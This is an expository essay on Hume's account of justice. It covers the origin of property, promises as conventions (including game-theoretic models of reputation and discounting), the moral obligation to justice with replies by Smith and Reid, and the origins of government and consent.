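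For example, suppose that a German, a Frenchman and a Spaniard quarrel over three bottles of wine, a Rhenish, a Burgundy and a Port. An umpire who wanted to look impartial would naturally give each man the wine of his own country. (Hume's example gives the Spaniard the Port, although Port is Portuguese.) Any other division would also have ended the quarrel if all three had accepted it, but this one comes to mind first. Similarly, people regard a man who lands on a small desert island as possessing all of it, but if the island is as large as Great Britain, they allow him only what he occupies.

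Sometimes more than one answer comes to mind when people ask who owns a thing. Hume takes an example from the writers on natural law, in which two groups of Greek colonists hear of a deserted city and each send a messenger to check. The report is true, and the messengers race to claim the city. The slower one throws his spear and fixes it in the gates before the other arrives, which leaves it unclear which colony owns the city.

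The messengers run to the gates rather than to some stretch of wall because the gates are the most conspicuous part of the city, and the imagination easily takes them for the whole. Their actions count only because the colonies sent them. Touching the gates or lodging a spear in them connects a colony with the city but does not give anyone control of it. Hume can find no standard for deciding which connection is better, so he calls the dispute "impossible to be decided".

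The colonists still have to live somewhere, and both sides would do better with an arbitrary decision than with a war. Hume leaves such cases to law, which fixes "what the principles of human nature have left undetermin'd". He adds in the appendix that a judge's earlier decision, even if made for no good reason, becomes a good reason for deciding the next case the same way. If a court had once ruled in favour of the spear, later messengers would know that a spear could secure their claim.

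### Labour, instinct and need

In Locke's theory, a person comes to own an unowned thing by mixing his labour with it. Hume has three objections. First, people sometimes come to own things without working on them, as when someone takes possession of a meadow by grazing cattle there. Second, the theory is needlessly roundabout, because it relies on the rule of accession: a man owns his labour, and therefore owns whatever he joins to it. Third, we can't literally join labour to anything. We can only alter the thing, and this creates the kind of relation on which Hume thinks property rests.

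A follower of Locke could answer the first objection by saying that herding is work, although it is odd that herding should earn the herdsman the land as well as the grass. The second objection is stronger, because Locke's argument assumes without explanation that owning one thing gives a person a right to whatever he joins to it. Hume accepts that labour matters. In the *Enquiry*, he says that people should keep what they produce because this encourages industry, and that it would be unkind to take away what someone has "acquired by his sweat and labour".

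One advantage of Locke's theory is that it lets people criticise the rules they live under. Waldron (1994), in *The Advantages and Difficulties of the Humean Theory of Property*, notes the limit that commentators most often find in Locke, that a person who takes something must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Hume's first man ashore gets the whole of his small island whether or not he leaves anything for the second. Worse, Hume lists "the work of our slaves" beside garden fruit and calves as an example of accession. He is describing what people count as property. He can criticise a rule that harms society, but he can't say that the slave had a natural right to the product of his work, and Locke's theory at least gives a reason to say so.

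The Scottish philosopher Henry Home, Lord Kames, thought that people feel this right directly. Liberty Fund's *Lord Kames states that the "hoarding appetite" is part of human nature* quotes his claim that every man is aware of a relation between himself and the fruits of his labour, that everyone else is aware of it too, and that all languages have words for "yours" and "mine". Hume had argued in the *Enquiry* that no single instinct could pick out property, because people acquire it by industry, inheritance, contract and many other means, which lawyers have filled volumes trying to define. Birds of one species build the same nest everywhere, while people's houses and property laws vary, even though nearly all houses have roofs and nearly all societies protect possession. This is a good argument against a general instinct for property, but it doesn't rule out a much simpler feeling that what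 I have made is mine, which might have helped people settle on their first rules.

People might not need private property, even if Hume has explained why they need some rules of ownership. Panichas describes a "trusteeship system" in which people own things only while they need or use them and the community looks after the rest. He thinks Hume rejects such a system because Hume believes only the prospect of unlimited future gain could restrain insatiable greed. But people often override desires that never go away. A hunger striker refuses food, and someone who always wants to watch television will still get up for a drink. If people can restrain greed in the same way, Panichas argues, private property isn't the only way to make possession secure.

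This is a fair criticism of Hume's psychology, but he has a better argument against trusteeship, the one he used against giving things to whoever could use them best. Somebody would have to decide whether I still needed my second coat, and my neighbours and I would probably disagree. How serious this problem is depends on the size of the group and the kind of goods. A village may know who is using the common pasture, but a large city would find it much harder to keep track of everyone's coats.

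## How a convention creates promises (1740)

Secure property and transfer by consent let people swap things that are in front of them, but a farmer who works for his neighbour today in return for the neighbour's labour next week needs a promise. In *Of the obligation of promises*, Hume claims that a promise would not be intelligible before human conventions had established it, and that even if it were intelligible, it would not put anyone under a moral obligation (T 3.2.5.1).

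Hume thinks that two people without any conventions could not bind themselves by a promise, even if they could read each other's thoughts. Knowing each other's intentions would not be enough, because neither would find a promise in the other's thoughts.

### Looking for the act of mind

Hume argues that if promises were natural, some act of the mind would have to accompany the words "I promise", and the obligation would have to depend on that act. He doesn't explain why, but Cohon offers a reason. The words alone are not enough, since they don't bind someone who says them as an obvious joke. Nothing else seems to happen in the outside world when a person promises, except that someone hears him, so whatever makes the difference is presumably in his mind. It can't be an ordinary motive such as kindness, because people can promise almost anything, and the things they promise need have nothing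 else in common.

Hume considers four candidates for the mental act that a promise expresses. The first is a *resolution* to act, but a resolution alone never obliges anyone. If I resolve to see a film and then change my mind, I have wronged nobody. The second is a *desire* to act, which isn't necessary because people can promise things they don't want to do, and even say so at the time. The third is *willing the action*, which Hume rules out because he thinks the will affects only present actions, and a promise concerns the future. Cohon adds that if promising required a will to perform, a liar who never meant to keep his promise would not be bound by it.

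That leaves *willing the obligation*, which Hume considers absurd, although it fits the common saying that we are bound by our own consent. In his theory, I have an obligation to do something when my failure to do it would displease people in the way that vice does. To create a new obligation, I would have to create this feeling, and we can no more change our feelings by an act of will than "the motions of the heavens". We can change them by doing something else. In Cohon's example, someone who enjoys playing the piano can make it unpleasant by pouring a disgusting liquid on the keys, but not just by willing it to be unpleasant.

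This argument won't persuade anyone who thinks we discover what is right by reason rather than feeling, so Hume adds a footnote for people who think morality consists in relations between things. On their view, a new obligation requires a new relation. Hume argues that an act of will changes nothing else in the universe, so it can't create the obligation. They might reply that the act of will is itself a new thing, which creates new relations. Hume answers that I would then be willing my own act of willing, and would never reach anything definite that I willed.

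Cohon suspects that this circle may be harmless, and the footnote seems weaker than the main argument. A promise also changes something outside the speaker's mind, because someone has heard it and may now rely on it. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon later explained promises without appealing to a convention, partly along these lines.

Hume supports his claim about obligation by arguing that even if someone could will an obligation, he would not succeed in creating one. Cohon compares this to trying to move a matchbox across the room by willpower. Pomona College's *Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of course notes, treats this as the same argument as before, because it also relies on the will's inability to create feelings. That seems right, but Hume also has a separate argument, a version of the circle argument. Humanity would lead people to relieve the miserable even if they had no duty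 to do so, but if they thought promises carried no obligation, they would feel no inclination to keep them (T 3.2.5.6). So before there are conventions, people have no natural motive to keep their word, and others cannot blame someone who breaks it for lacking one.

### Two harvests

Hume traces promises to the same selfishness and limited generosity that gave rise to property. The rules of property leave people unable to make many useful exchanges. A man can't transfer a house twenty leagues away, because he can't hand it over. He can't transfer "ten bushels of corn" either, because those words don't pick out any particular heap. He also can't exchange a day of his own work for a day of someone else's.

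Suppose your corn is ripe today and mine will be ripe tomorrow. We would both gain if I helped you today and you helped me tomorrow. But I have no kindness for you, and I know you have none for me, so I expect you to take my help and give none back. I leave you to work alone, you do the same to me, and we both lose our harvests. Hume's two rowers don't have this problem, as the Pomona College notes point out, because they pull their oars at the same time.

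Hume doesn't think I could rely on your gratitude. You would know that I had helped you for my own sake, which would weaken your obligation to be grateful and set you an example of selfishness.

Some invented numbers make the difficulty clearer. Suppose that a farmer gains 3 by receiving help and loses 1 by giving it. If we both help, we each gain 2. But once I have helped you, you already have your 3, and you can avoid losing 1 by staying at home tomorrow. I expect you to do that, which would leave me 1 worse off, so I don't help you, and neither of us gains anything.

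Now suppose that we are neighbours for many seasons, and that I will never help you again if you once let me down. You can still save 1 by refusing this season, but you will lose the 2 you would have gained in every later season. Let *d* be the weight you give to next season compared with this one. It is a number between 0 and 1, and it is lower if you are impatient or think that one of us may move away. A gain of 2 is worth 2*d* to you now if it comes next season, 2*d*² if it comes the season after, and so on, which adds up to 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping your word pays if this total is at least the 1 you would save by breaking it:

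2*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1, which means *d* ≥ 1/3.

A farmer who cares half as much about next season as about this one will therefore return the help, but one who is about to sell the farm and leave will not.

In *Covenants and reputations*, Vanderschraaf (2007) proves a more general result for a community in which people keep changing partners and refuse to deal with anyone who has ever cheated an honest partner. His formula also gives 1/3 with the numbers above if everyone has a partner each season.

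A long future doesn't guarantee that anyone will help, however. If I am sure that you will refuse whatever I do, I would still be foolish to help you. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, compares this to Rousseau's story about hunters. They can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Each does best to hunt the deer if he expects the others to, and otherwise to go after the hare. The prospect of future dealings gives selfish people a reason to cooperate, but only if they already trust one another to some extent.

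### What the words add

People can return help to get more help later without promising anything, and Hume describes them doing so before he mentions any words for promising. He thinks people invented the words "I promise" to distinguish this kind of trade from favours between friends. I may help someone I love without expecting to gain by it, and he may help me later only to repay my kindness. If I turned up in your field and started work, you could say afterwards that you had taken my help as a present, unless you had promised to help me in return.

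According to Hume, someone who makes a promise expresses a resolution and accepts the penalty of never being trusted again if he breaks his promise (T 3.2.5.10). By expressing the resolution alone, he would only tell others about motives he already had, but the penalty gives him a new one. Cohon compares his eligibility for other people's trust to a security deposit, which he forfeits if he doesn't perform.

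The penalty exists because people who hear the words trust the speaker to do what he has promised, and stop trusting him if he doesn't. Hume thinks that even "savage and uncultivated" people would quickly see the advantages of this. When he writes that they "agree to be true to their word", he means only a convention of the kind that created property, not a promise to keep promises. The convention doesn't require anyone to become less selfish, a change Hume thinks only an omnipotent being could bring about.

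In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohon notes that Hume has in mind promises made "at arm's length", by people pursuing their own interests. This leaves out many promises, such as a man's promise to a friend that he will come to her wedding, which isn't a trade. Perhaps people first invented the words of a promise for use in trade and then found them useful among friends too, but Hume doesn't say so.

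The penalty also depends on other people finding out who has broken a promise. A cheated farmer always knows, but someone who deals with many strangers can cheat one and move on to the next. Vanderschraaf calculates what happens if the community discovers only some of the cheating. With the harvest numbers, if the community discovers half of it, *d* must be at least 1/2 for honesty to be worthwhile. If it discovers a tenth, *d* must be at least 5/6.

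Vanderschraaf also ran computer simulations of a community with gossip but no public announcements. Half the members were "Humeans", who kept faith with everyone except people on their blacklists and swapped blacklists with their partners. The other half were "Fooles", named after Hobbes's character. When the Fooles cheated at every opportunity, they soon got a bad reputation and did much worse than the Humeans. But when they cheated only a third of the time and put their victims' names on the blacklists they shared, they did better than the Humeans over 500 rounds. Fooles who cheated three quarters of the time had lost their lead by about the 600th round of a longer run, so gossip can still remove the advantage of frequent cheating.

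These communities are much simpler than real ones, but the result seriously challenges the view that fear for one's reputation is always enough. Vanderschraaf concludes that it can be enough where something publicly exposes the cheats, such as a reliable judge or a church with truthful ministers. Hume does not rely on this fear alone. He calls interest only "the first obligation" to keep promises, and says that a moral feeling later joins it.

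### Jokes, lies and robbers

Once people think of keeping promises as a duty, they find it hard to understand how a form of words could create one. Hume says that they therefore "feign" the act of mind he has just rejected, and suppose that the promiser wills his obligation into existence. Haakonssen thought they did this to hide from themselves that they keep promises only out of self-interest. Cohon objects that they would have just as much to hide about property, yet Hume mentions an imaginary act of mind only for promises. She suggests that people hardly notice the duty to leave others' goods alone, because it is always there, while every promise produces a new duty that seems to need explaining. Her reading fits the text better, and it also means that someone could give up the fiction and still keep his promises.

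Hume thinks that the rules about which promises count also show that no act of mind creates the obligation (T 3.2.5.13). An unexpressed act of will binds nobody. Someone who says the words of a promise is bound even if he secretly resolves nothing and wills no obligation. But he is not bound if he doesn't know what the words mean, or if he is plainly joking. A man who is trying to deceive us is still bound if we accept his promise, even if we see through the deception.

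These rules make sense if their purpose is to let people rely on one another. If secret reservations released people from their promises, nobody could safely accept one. If jokes were binding, people would have to be very careful in casual conversation. And if a promise lapsed whenever the hearer saw through it, a liar could escape his obligations by making his insincerity obvious.

Hume calls the rules "contradictions", which is a little unfair to his opponents. An ordinary liar doesn't intend to do what he promises, but he may well intend to bind himself, since that is how he gets what he wants. Anyone who thinks that willing the obligation makes a promise binding can therefore explain why the liar is bound. The case that supports Hume is the secret reservation, which his opponents can't explain because the speaker is bound without intending either to do what he promises or to bind himself.

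Hume finds promising as mysterious as transubstantiation and holy orders (T 3.2.5.14), because in all three a form of words and an intention appear to change what something is. In transubstantiation, a priest's words are supposed to turn bread and wine into the body and blood of Christ, and holy orders are supposed to give a man the permanent character of a priest. Theologians commonly held that the priest's intention makes the sacrament. Hume notes the "terrible consequences" of this view, on which a priest who secretly withdraws his intention commits a serious crime but performs no baptism or communion.

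People never adopted a similar doctrine about promises, because it would have been too inconvenient. Hume explains that people care more about small evils in this life than about great ones in the next. He admits that the theologians are more consistent, once one accepts their absurd starting point. He thinks this is because no public interest interfered with their reasoning, whereas people adapted the rules of promising to make them useful.

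Hume's last example concerns force (T 3.2.5.15). A dangerously wounded man who promises a surgeon a reasonable sum to cure him has to pay it, but a man who promises money to a robber does not, although he too may be trying to save his life. Hume argues that force is not essentially different from any other hope or fear that leads people to make promises. He concludes that we judge the two promises differently only because of the public interest, which is presumably served by paying surgeons but not robbers.

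The obvious reply is that the robber created the danger and the surgeon didn't. This doesn't help anyone who thinks the promiser's will creates the obligation, because the promiser may be just as willing to pay the robber as the surgeon. But it suggests that people could tell the two cases apart without considering the public interest.

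## How interest becomes moral duty (1740 to 1788)

Once people have rules about property and promises, each person has a selfish reason to keep the rules, which Hume calls the *natural obligation* to justice. People also feel that keeping the rules is virtuous and breaking them is vicious. Hume calls this feeling the *moral obligation*, and the second of his two questions about justice is where it comes from (T 3.2.2.23).

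Self-interest becomes a weaker motive for respecting property as society grows. In a small group, everyone can see that theft leads to quarrels that could break up the group, so interest alone keeps people honest. In a tribe or a nation, a single theft makes no visible difference. A man who pockets a stranger's purse still depends on the general security of property, but he easily forgets this and takes the smaller, immediate gain.

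People notice injustice much more reliably when someone else commits it, because they have no temptation to overlook it. Even a theft that costs us nothing displeases us, Hume argues, because we think it harmful to society and to anyone who has to deal with the thief. We share their uneasiness through sympathy. Since we use "vice" for whatever in human actions makes us uneasy "upon the general survey", we call the theft vicious.

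This explains only why we blame others. Hume gives two reasons why we also blame ourselves. First, a general rule "reaches beyond those instances, from which it arose", so someone who has learned to dislike theft dislikes it even when he is the thief. Second, we sympathise with what people feel about us, so a man who has stolen from his neighbours shares some of their disgust at him, even though he profited from the theft.

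### How sympathy reaches a stranger

Sympathy has to start from what a person can observe, because nobody perceives another's feelings directly. Suppose a thief has emptied a farmer's barn, and I meet the farmer on the road. His face and voice give me an idea of his distress, and that idea grows vivid enough to become distress of my own. Hume thinks imagination is strong enough that people sometimes make themselves ill by thinking about a disease.

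In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, from the last part of the *Treatise*, Hume adds that we can also infer a feeling from its cause. If he were present at a terrible operation, he says, the sight of the assistants laying out bandages and heating the irons would fill him with pity and terror before the surgeon had begun. In the same way, I could look at the empty barn and feel for the farmer before he came home. This matters for justice because people often hear about a theft and condemn it without ever seeing the victim.

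Hume concludes that sympathy is the source of our esteem for all the artificial virtues. The people who invented the rules were thinking mainly of their own interest, but we admire honesty in distant countries and ages, where we have nothing to gain from it. We admire it as a means to the good of society. A means pleases us only if its end does, and the good of strangers can please us only through sympathy.

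Sympathy is stronger toward people close to us, but our moral judgments are not supposed to depend on distance. We approve of the same qualities in China as in England. Hume answers this difficulty by saying that people correct for their position, as they do when they look at objects. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces, but nobody says it has become less beautiful. Similarly, a man may feel more affection for his diligent servant than for Marcus Brutus, the Roman patriot, without thinking the servant the better man. He knows he would admire Brutus much more if Brutus were as close to him as the servant is.

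People need this correction to talk to one another. If everyone judged characters only from his own position, he would constantly contradict other people, and also himself, since a stranger may later become his friend. People therefore settle on a common point of view. They set aside their own interests and consider how someone's character affects him and those who deal with him, because only the interests of these people look the same to every spectator.

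Hume admits that the correction often changes what people say more than what they feel. A badly planned house displeases me because I sympathise with whoever has to live in it, but I may still refuse to give a shilling toward rebuilding it. This lets him explain how people with limited generosity can all approve of justice, since approval requires no sacrifice. But it also means a thief could sincerely disapprove of his own theft and go on stealing. Sympathy, Hume writes, is "too weak to controul our passions", so something has to strengthen it.

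### Politicians, parents and reputation

Politicians praise honesty and denounce theft because this makes people easier to govern. Hume thinks they can extend natural feelings beyond their original limits, and may occasionally produce approval of a particular action on their own. But he argues against Mandeville that "nature must furnish the materials" (T 3.2.2.25). If people had no moral feelings already, he says, words like "honourable" and "blameable" would mean no more to them than words in an unknown language. Hume later adds that people admire some qualities, such as wit, that do the public no particular good, so politicians would have had little reason to invent that admiration.

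Mandeville could reply that nature did supply the materials, pride and shame, and that a clever flatterer can attach these to anything he likes. Hume's account of fame suggests an answer. He holds that people praise us only for qualities that would make us proud anyway if we had them, and that praise gives us little pleasure unless we agree with it. A soldier, for example, hardly cares whether anyone thinks him eloquent. If this is right, flattering people for their honesty would have had little effect unless they already saw something good in it. The answer works better for adults than for children, who, Hume himself says, "implicitly embrace every opinion propos'd to them".

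Upbringing is a stronger influence than political speeches. Parents see that an honest man is more useful to himself and to others, and that honesty is firmer when habit supports self-interest, so they teach their children from infancy that it is honourable to keep the rules and base to break them. Hume thinks feelings acquired this way can become almost as firm as the most essential principles of human nature (T 3.2.2.26). This would explain why an honest adult repays a loan without calculating his gain, and why his honesty may seem inborn to him.

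The limit Hume sets on what politicians can do seems to apply to parents too, though he doesn't set a separate one for them. A child who could feel neither approval nor blame might learn that stealing leads to a beating, but could hardly learn that it is base. Upbringing also can't explain why the first parents to teach honesty valued it, though Hume has already explained that by interest and sympathy.

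Concern for reputation comes last, because nobody can win a good name by being honest until people think well of honesty. It then becomes a powerful motive, since Hume thinks nothing affects a man's reputation more than how he treats other people's property. This concern also depends on sympathy, which makes some people's opinions matter more than others'. Hume observes that men of good family who become poor often leave home and take menial work among strangers, because they feel contempt most keenly when it comes from relations who are also neighbours.

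The same observation suggests that a man will worry less about his reputation when he is far from home. Reputation also depends on other people's beliefs, which may be false. Hume notes that plagiarists enjoy praise they know they don't deserve, and a thief whom everyone thinks honest could presumably enjoy his good name too. Upbringing is a stronger restraint here, because a man who has learned to find theft disgusting will be disgusted by his own, whether or not anyone finds out.

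### Smith and the single guinea

Hume claimed that nature had given the mind no special principle for justice and had "trusted this affair entirely to the conduct of men" (Hume, T 3.2.6.1). But his friend Adam Smith argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that nature had supplied such a principle, resentment, which he called "the safeguard of justice".

On Smith's account, a person who suffers an injury resents it and wants to punish whoever did it. A spectator imagines himself in the victim's place, finds that he would feel the same, and so approves of the punishment. Vaccari (2023) explains in *Hume on Justice as a Virtue* how this sympathy differs from Hume's. Hume's spectator comes to feel what the other person actually feels, while Smith's feels what he himself would feel in that person's situation.

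Resentment also explains why we may force people to be just but not to be generous. A man who won't help someone who once helped him is hateful, Smith says, but he has done nobody positive harm, so a spectator won't support using force against him. For the most part, justice only requires us to leave others alone, and we can often meet all its requirements "by sitting still and doing nothing".

Smith agreed with Hume that society would collapse without justice, but he denied that people first condemn injustice for this reason. Resentment preserves society even though resentful people rarely have society in mind, just as the wheels of a watch show the time without intending to. Even the most unthinking people hate fraud and like to see it punished, but few have considered whether society could survive without justice.

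He supported this with several comparisons. If someone steals a guinea from a man who has a thousand, the man prosecutes because he wants that guinea back, not because he fears for his whole fortune. Similarly, when someone murders a stranger, we demand punishment because of what happened to the victim, not because society has lost a member. We can share even an odious man's resentment if he did nothing to provoke the injury.

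Smith also compared a murderer with a sentinel who falls asleep on watch. Military law punishes the sentinel with death because his carelessness might endanger the whole army. A humane person may accept this as necessary, but only with effort, and would be glad if the sentinel could be saved. The same person applauds the murderer's execution and would be furious if the murderer escaped. Smith took this difference as proof that our approval of the two punishments rests on different principles. He added that people hope God will punish injustice after death, even though punishment there can't deter anyone still alive.

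Smith did allow public interest a smaller role. He thought people consider it when they have to defend the rules to someone who ridicules them, or when they begin to pity a criminal on his way to execution and need to remind themselves why he should die.

Some commentators, including D. D. Raphael, who edited Smith's book, think the objection shows that Hume makes ordinary moral feeling too intellectual. Collison (2017), in *Parents, Politicians, and the Public*, replies that Smith never names Hume here, and that Hume himself called the public interest "too remote and too sublime" a motive for most people. This is only a partial defence, because Hume's remark is about why people pay their debts, and Smith is asking why they condemn those who don't. Collison's point about social conditioning is a better defence, because an unthinking man who has never reflected on society can still detest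 fraud if his parents taught him to.

A more direct reply is that Hume's spectator often sympathises with the victim too. Vaccari points out that when Hume explains why distant injustice displeases us, he says we share the "uneasiness" of the people who come near the unjust man. Vaccari takes this uneasiness to include the victim's resentment. Hume doesn't use the word "resentment" there, and he goes on to call "sympathy with public interest" the source of moral approval, so the passage supports both Vaccari's reading and one based on sympathy with the public.

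The evidence from the *Enquiry* is clearer. In a passage Vaccari quotes, Hume says that the harm to the individual is "a great source of that universal blame" that follows every injustice (EPM App. 3.11). If you take my coat, you disappoint my expectation of keeping it, and so offend every bystander as well as me. Hume adds that people often take an offence less seriously when it injures the community without hurting anyone in particular. He published this eight years before Smith wrote about the sentinel, and it explains that case fairly well.

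But Hume also insists in this passage that no such private harm could occur if people had not first established rules for the public good. The rich man resents the theft of his guinea because it is *his* guinea, and on Hume's theory it is his only because there is a convention about property. So both may be right, Smith about what people feel when they hear of a theft and Hume about what makes it a theft. Hume could answer the point about punishment after death by saying that a general rule extends the feeling to cases where punishment no longer does any good.

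Smith still has the advantage when the victim hardly suffers and the offender is more appealing. Suppose a poor man refuses to repay a rich miser who will never miss the money. A spectator who only caught the feelings of the two men might well side with the debtor. Hume recognises that judges often take from the poor to give to the rich, and that particular people affect the imagination more than the general good does. He has to rely heavily on the general rule and on upbringing to explain why we still blame the debtor, whereas Smith needs only to ask how we would feel if someone refused to repay us.

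### Reid on favours and injuries

Thomas Reid, who succeeded Smith as professor of moral philosophy at Glasgow, argued in *Essays on the Active Powers of the Human Mind* (1788) that Hume's own admissions made justice a natural virtue. On Reid's account, a favour gives someone a benefit that was not due to him, and an injury deprives him of something that was. Recognising either therefore requires some idea of what is due to people, which is the idea of justice. Hume accepts that gratitude and resentment are natural, so Reid thinks he must accept that the idea of justice is natural too. Powell and Yaffe examine this argument in detail in *Reid on Favors, Injuries, and the Natural Virtue of Justice*.

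Reid knew that small children are grateful for anything pleasant and resent anything unpleasant. As they grow up, they begin to consider whether the other person meant to help or harm them, and whether they had a claim to the thing. Powell and Yaffe illustrate this with a man who makes a birdhouse out of wood that nobody had ever possessed. The wind carries it off, and a stranger brings it back. The man may be grateful for the stranger's trouble, but on Reid's view he won't be grateful for the birdhouse itself, as a child would be, because it was already his.

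Hume could reply that people may react differently to the two cases without having any idea of justice. Powell and Yaffe point out that goosebumps vary with the temperature, but this doesn't show that anybody has a concept of temperature. They conclude that Reid's argument works if we accept his view of the mind, on which adults act on judgments about their duty, and fails if we accept Hume's. This seems a little too generous to Reid, because Hume has two other replies that depend less on a theory of concepts.

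One reply is that the man with the birdhouse probably grew up among people who own what they make. If upbringing can make a feeling almost as firm as an instinct, his reaction doesn't tell us how he would have felt without any conventions. The other reply is that, for Hume, people without conventions can think someone has wronged them, but their judgments are as partial as their affections (T 3.2.2.8). If I take corn from your hut to feed my children, you will resent it, and if you stop me, my family will resent you. Both feelings are natural, but neither settles who should have the corn.

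Reid also tried to escape the circle argument by distinguishing the goodness of an action from the goodness of the person who does it. Rescuing an innocent prisoner is a good kind of action even if mice do it by gnawing through his ropes, or if a malicious man does it to hurt him more. But neither the mice nor the man deserves credit. A person deserves credit for doing what he believes to be right, so a judge acts best when he has no motive except justice and a good conscience. If this is true, Hume was wrong to say that every virtuous action needs some motive besides the belief that it is right.

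The distinction describes the judge well, but it breaks the circle only if repaying a loan is already right, whatever anyone's motives are. Reid thought such actions are right by their nature. Hume would say the judge can be guided by justice alone because people have already made the laws he applies.

Reid also complains that Hume writes as if justice were only about property and promises. Smith, too, had ranked the laws that protect life above those that protect possessions, and put promises last. Powell and Yaffe note that Hume never denies that locking someone up against his will harms him, even where there are no conventions. Hume can say that wounding or imprisoning people is cruel, and that cruelty offends our natural humanity. Property needs a separate explanation because natural humanity doesn't determine who owns what.

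Hume's reason for treating violence and property separately is weaker than it looks. He thought that people have little to gain from injuring one another's bodies, but a slave owner gains a great deal by controlling other people's bodies. Rules against violence therefore restrain greed much as rules about property do, and people have a similar interest in agreeing on them. Hume could accept this and say that such rules rest on both humanity and convention, but then justice in Reid's wider sense would be only partly artificial.

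## Government and people born into conventions (1740 to 1748)

Hume thought that self-interest, conscience and reputation together would not keep a large society honest, so people invented government to enforce rules they already had. In *Of the source of allegiance*, he argues against Hobbes that a small, poor society can do without government for a long time, because where everyone has a hut and a bow, nobody gains much by taking his neighbour's. But no society can do without the rules of property and promising, so those rules must be older than government.

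Hume suspects that the first rulers were war captains, because sudden danger requires one person to give orders. His example is the "American tribes", whose captains, he says, lost their authority when peace returned. This description doesn't fit the Aztecs or the Incas, who had emperors. He thinks people learned in war what a ruler could do for them, and turned to one again when they had become rich enough to quarrel over their possessions.

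### Near and distant goods

Everyone gains from justice and almost everyone knows it, so Hume asks why anybody breaks the rules (T 3.2.7.1). He answers that things close to us in time or space strike the imagination more strongly than distant ones, so we desire them out of proportion to their value. A man will therefore steal a purse even though he depends on the security of property. He is also tempted when others steal, partly because he imitates them and partly because he would be a dupe if he alone held back.

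Hume argues that people can agree to restrain this weakness because it disappears when both goods are far away. If they always preferred the nearer good, they would never agree to a restraint. But when I think about what to do in a year's time, I always resolve to choose the greater good, and I waver only as the moment approaches.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a theft would gain a man 10 at once and lose him 15 a month later, when his neighbours stop trusting him. Suppose also he divides the value of anything *t* months away by 1 + *t*. On the day, the gain counts for 10 and the loss for 15/2, or 7.5, so he steals. A year earlier, the gain would have counted for 10/13, about 0.77, and the loss for 15/14, about 1.07, so he would have resolved not to. The constant weight *d* in the example of the two farmers can't produce this change of mind, because a year's delay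 would shrink the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

People can therefore agree in a calm moment to something that will restrain them later. Since they can't change their nature, they can instead change the situation of a few people, the magistrates, so that enforcing justice becomes the magistrates' nearest interest. Hume's magistrates have no personal stake in most of the disputes they hear, are satisfied with their own position, and gain directly from good order. They can also judge a quarrel more fairly than the people involved. In *Of Political Society* (1751), Hume still thought that people with enough foresight and strength of mind would need no government at all.

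Government also helps large numbers of people to work together. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows the other's mind and sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. Such an agreement is impossible among a thousand people, because the plan is too complicated and each of them looks for an excuse to leave the cost to the others. Magistrates can make everyone contribute, and Hume credits them with bridges, harbours, canals and fleets.

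The weak point in this theory is the magistrates, who prefer near goods as much as anyone else. A judge may find a bribe much nearer than the benefits of good order. Hume raises a related difficulty in a late essay, *Of the Origin of Government*, where he calls obedience a new duty that people had to invent to support justice. A man inclined to be a bad neighbour has the same motives to be a bad subject, so it seems unclear why the new duty should work better than the old one. Hume answers from experience that ambitious people want to rule, and once in power they usually have a visible interest in keeping order. They reward those who help them, and everyone else gets used to obeying. This explains fairly well how rulers control thieves, but it leaves open how the rulers themselves are kept in check.

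### Conquest and consent

Even a despot can't rely on force alone. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, Hume observes that the governed are always stronger than their governors, who have "nothing to support them but opinion". The two British parties of his time disagreed about what this opinion ought to be. The Tories traced a king's authority to God, and the Whigs traced it to an original contract, in which the people agreed to obey him on certain conditions.

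Hume examines both theories in *Of the Original Contract*, which he published in 1748 and enlarged in later editions. He tells the Tories that if providence authorises a king by putting him in power, it also authorises a constable or a pirate. He takes the contract more seriously, and grants that something like it must have happened once, because people are roughly equal in strength and one man could never have forced the first multitude to obey him. A chieftain persuaded them in one emergency after another, they found his help useful, and obedience gradually became a habit without any formal bargain.

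In the *Treatise*, Hume had allowed for a more formal agreement, in which people met, chose magistrates and promised to obey them. He added that allegiance soon "takes root of itself" (T 3.2.8.3). On either version, the first agreement is too old to bind anyone now. Parents can't consent for their remote descendants, and later conquests have destroyed the governments people first agreed to.

Hume claims that almost all governments on record began in conquest or usurpation. A bold man with an army can rule a people who outnumber his supporters a hundred to one, because he never lets his enemies find out how many they are. Even his own soldiers may want him gone without knowing that the others do too. The people share an interest in removing the usurper, but no convention forms, because each is unsure what the others want.

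Hume's opponents admired the revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William of Orange. Hume points out that it changed only the succession to the throne, and that a majority of seven hundred people made that change for nearly ten million. Athens was the most extensive democracy he knew of, but once women, slaves and foreigners are counted, fewer than a tenth of the people who had to obey its laws ever voted for them.

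A defender of the contract could reply that this history only proves that most governments have no right to obedience. Hume calls consent the "best and most sacred" foundation of government where it exists, but he won't accept that nearly every other government is illegitimate. He thinks general opinion is the only standard in moral questions, and people almost everywhere believe that they owe obedience to rulers they never chose. This argument is weaker than he supposes, because he admits in the *Treatise* that politicians take great trouble to make rebellion look wicked (T 3.2.8.7), so rulers helped create the opinion he appeals to.

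### The peasant and the sleeping passenger

Hume rejects the view that each person consents for himself by staying in a country he could leave. He argues that staying can express consent only if a man thinks the matter depends on his choice, and most people think they were born subjects. A poor peasant also isn't free to leave, because he knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume says we might as well claim that a man consents to a captain's authority by remaining on board, when someone carried him onto the ship asleep and he would have to jump into the ocean to get off.

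Hume adds that if staying in a country counted as consent to its government, people would have consented even to rulers they hated. Suppose that a usurper drives out a king and rules by force for ten years, until the king returns with a foreign army and the people welcome him. They lived quietly under both men, so by this standard they consented to the hated usurper as much as to the king. The truest case of tacit consent is a foreigner who knows a country's laws and decides to settle there, yet governments rely less on his allegiance than on that of natives.

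Locke had defended the argument from residence in the *Second Treatise of Government*. He agreed that a father can't bind his son, but explained that people overlook the consent of later generations because each person gives it separately, on coming of age. A son who wants his father's land, for instance, must accept the government that goes with it. Anyone who enjoys any part of a country consents tacitly, even by lodging there for a week or travelling on the highway, and he must obey the laws for as long as he does so.

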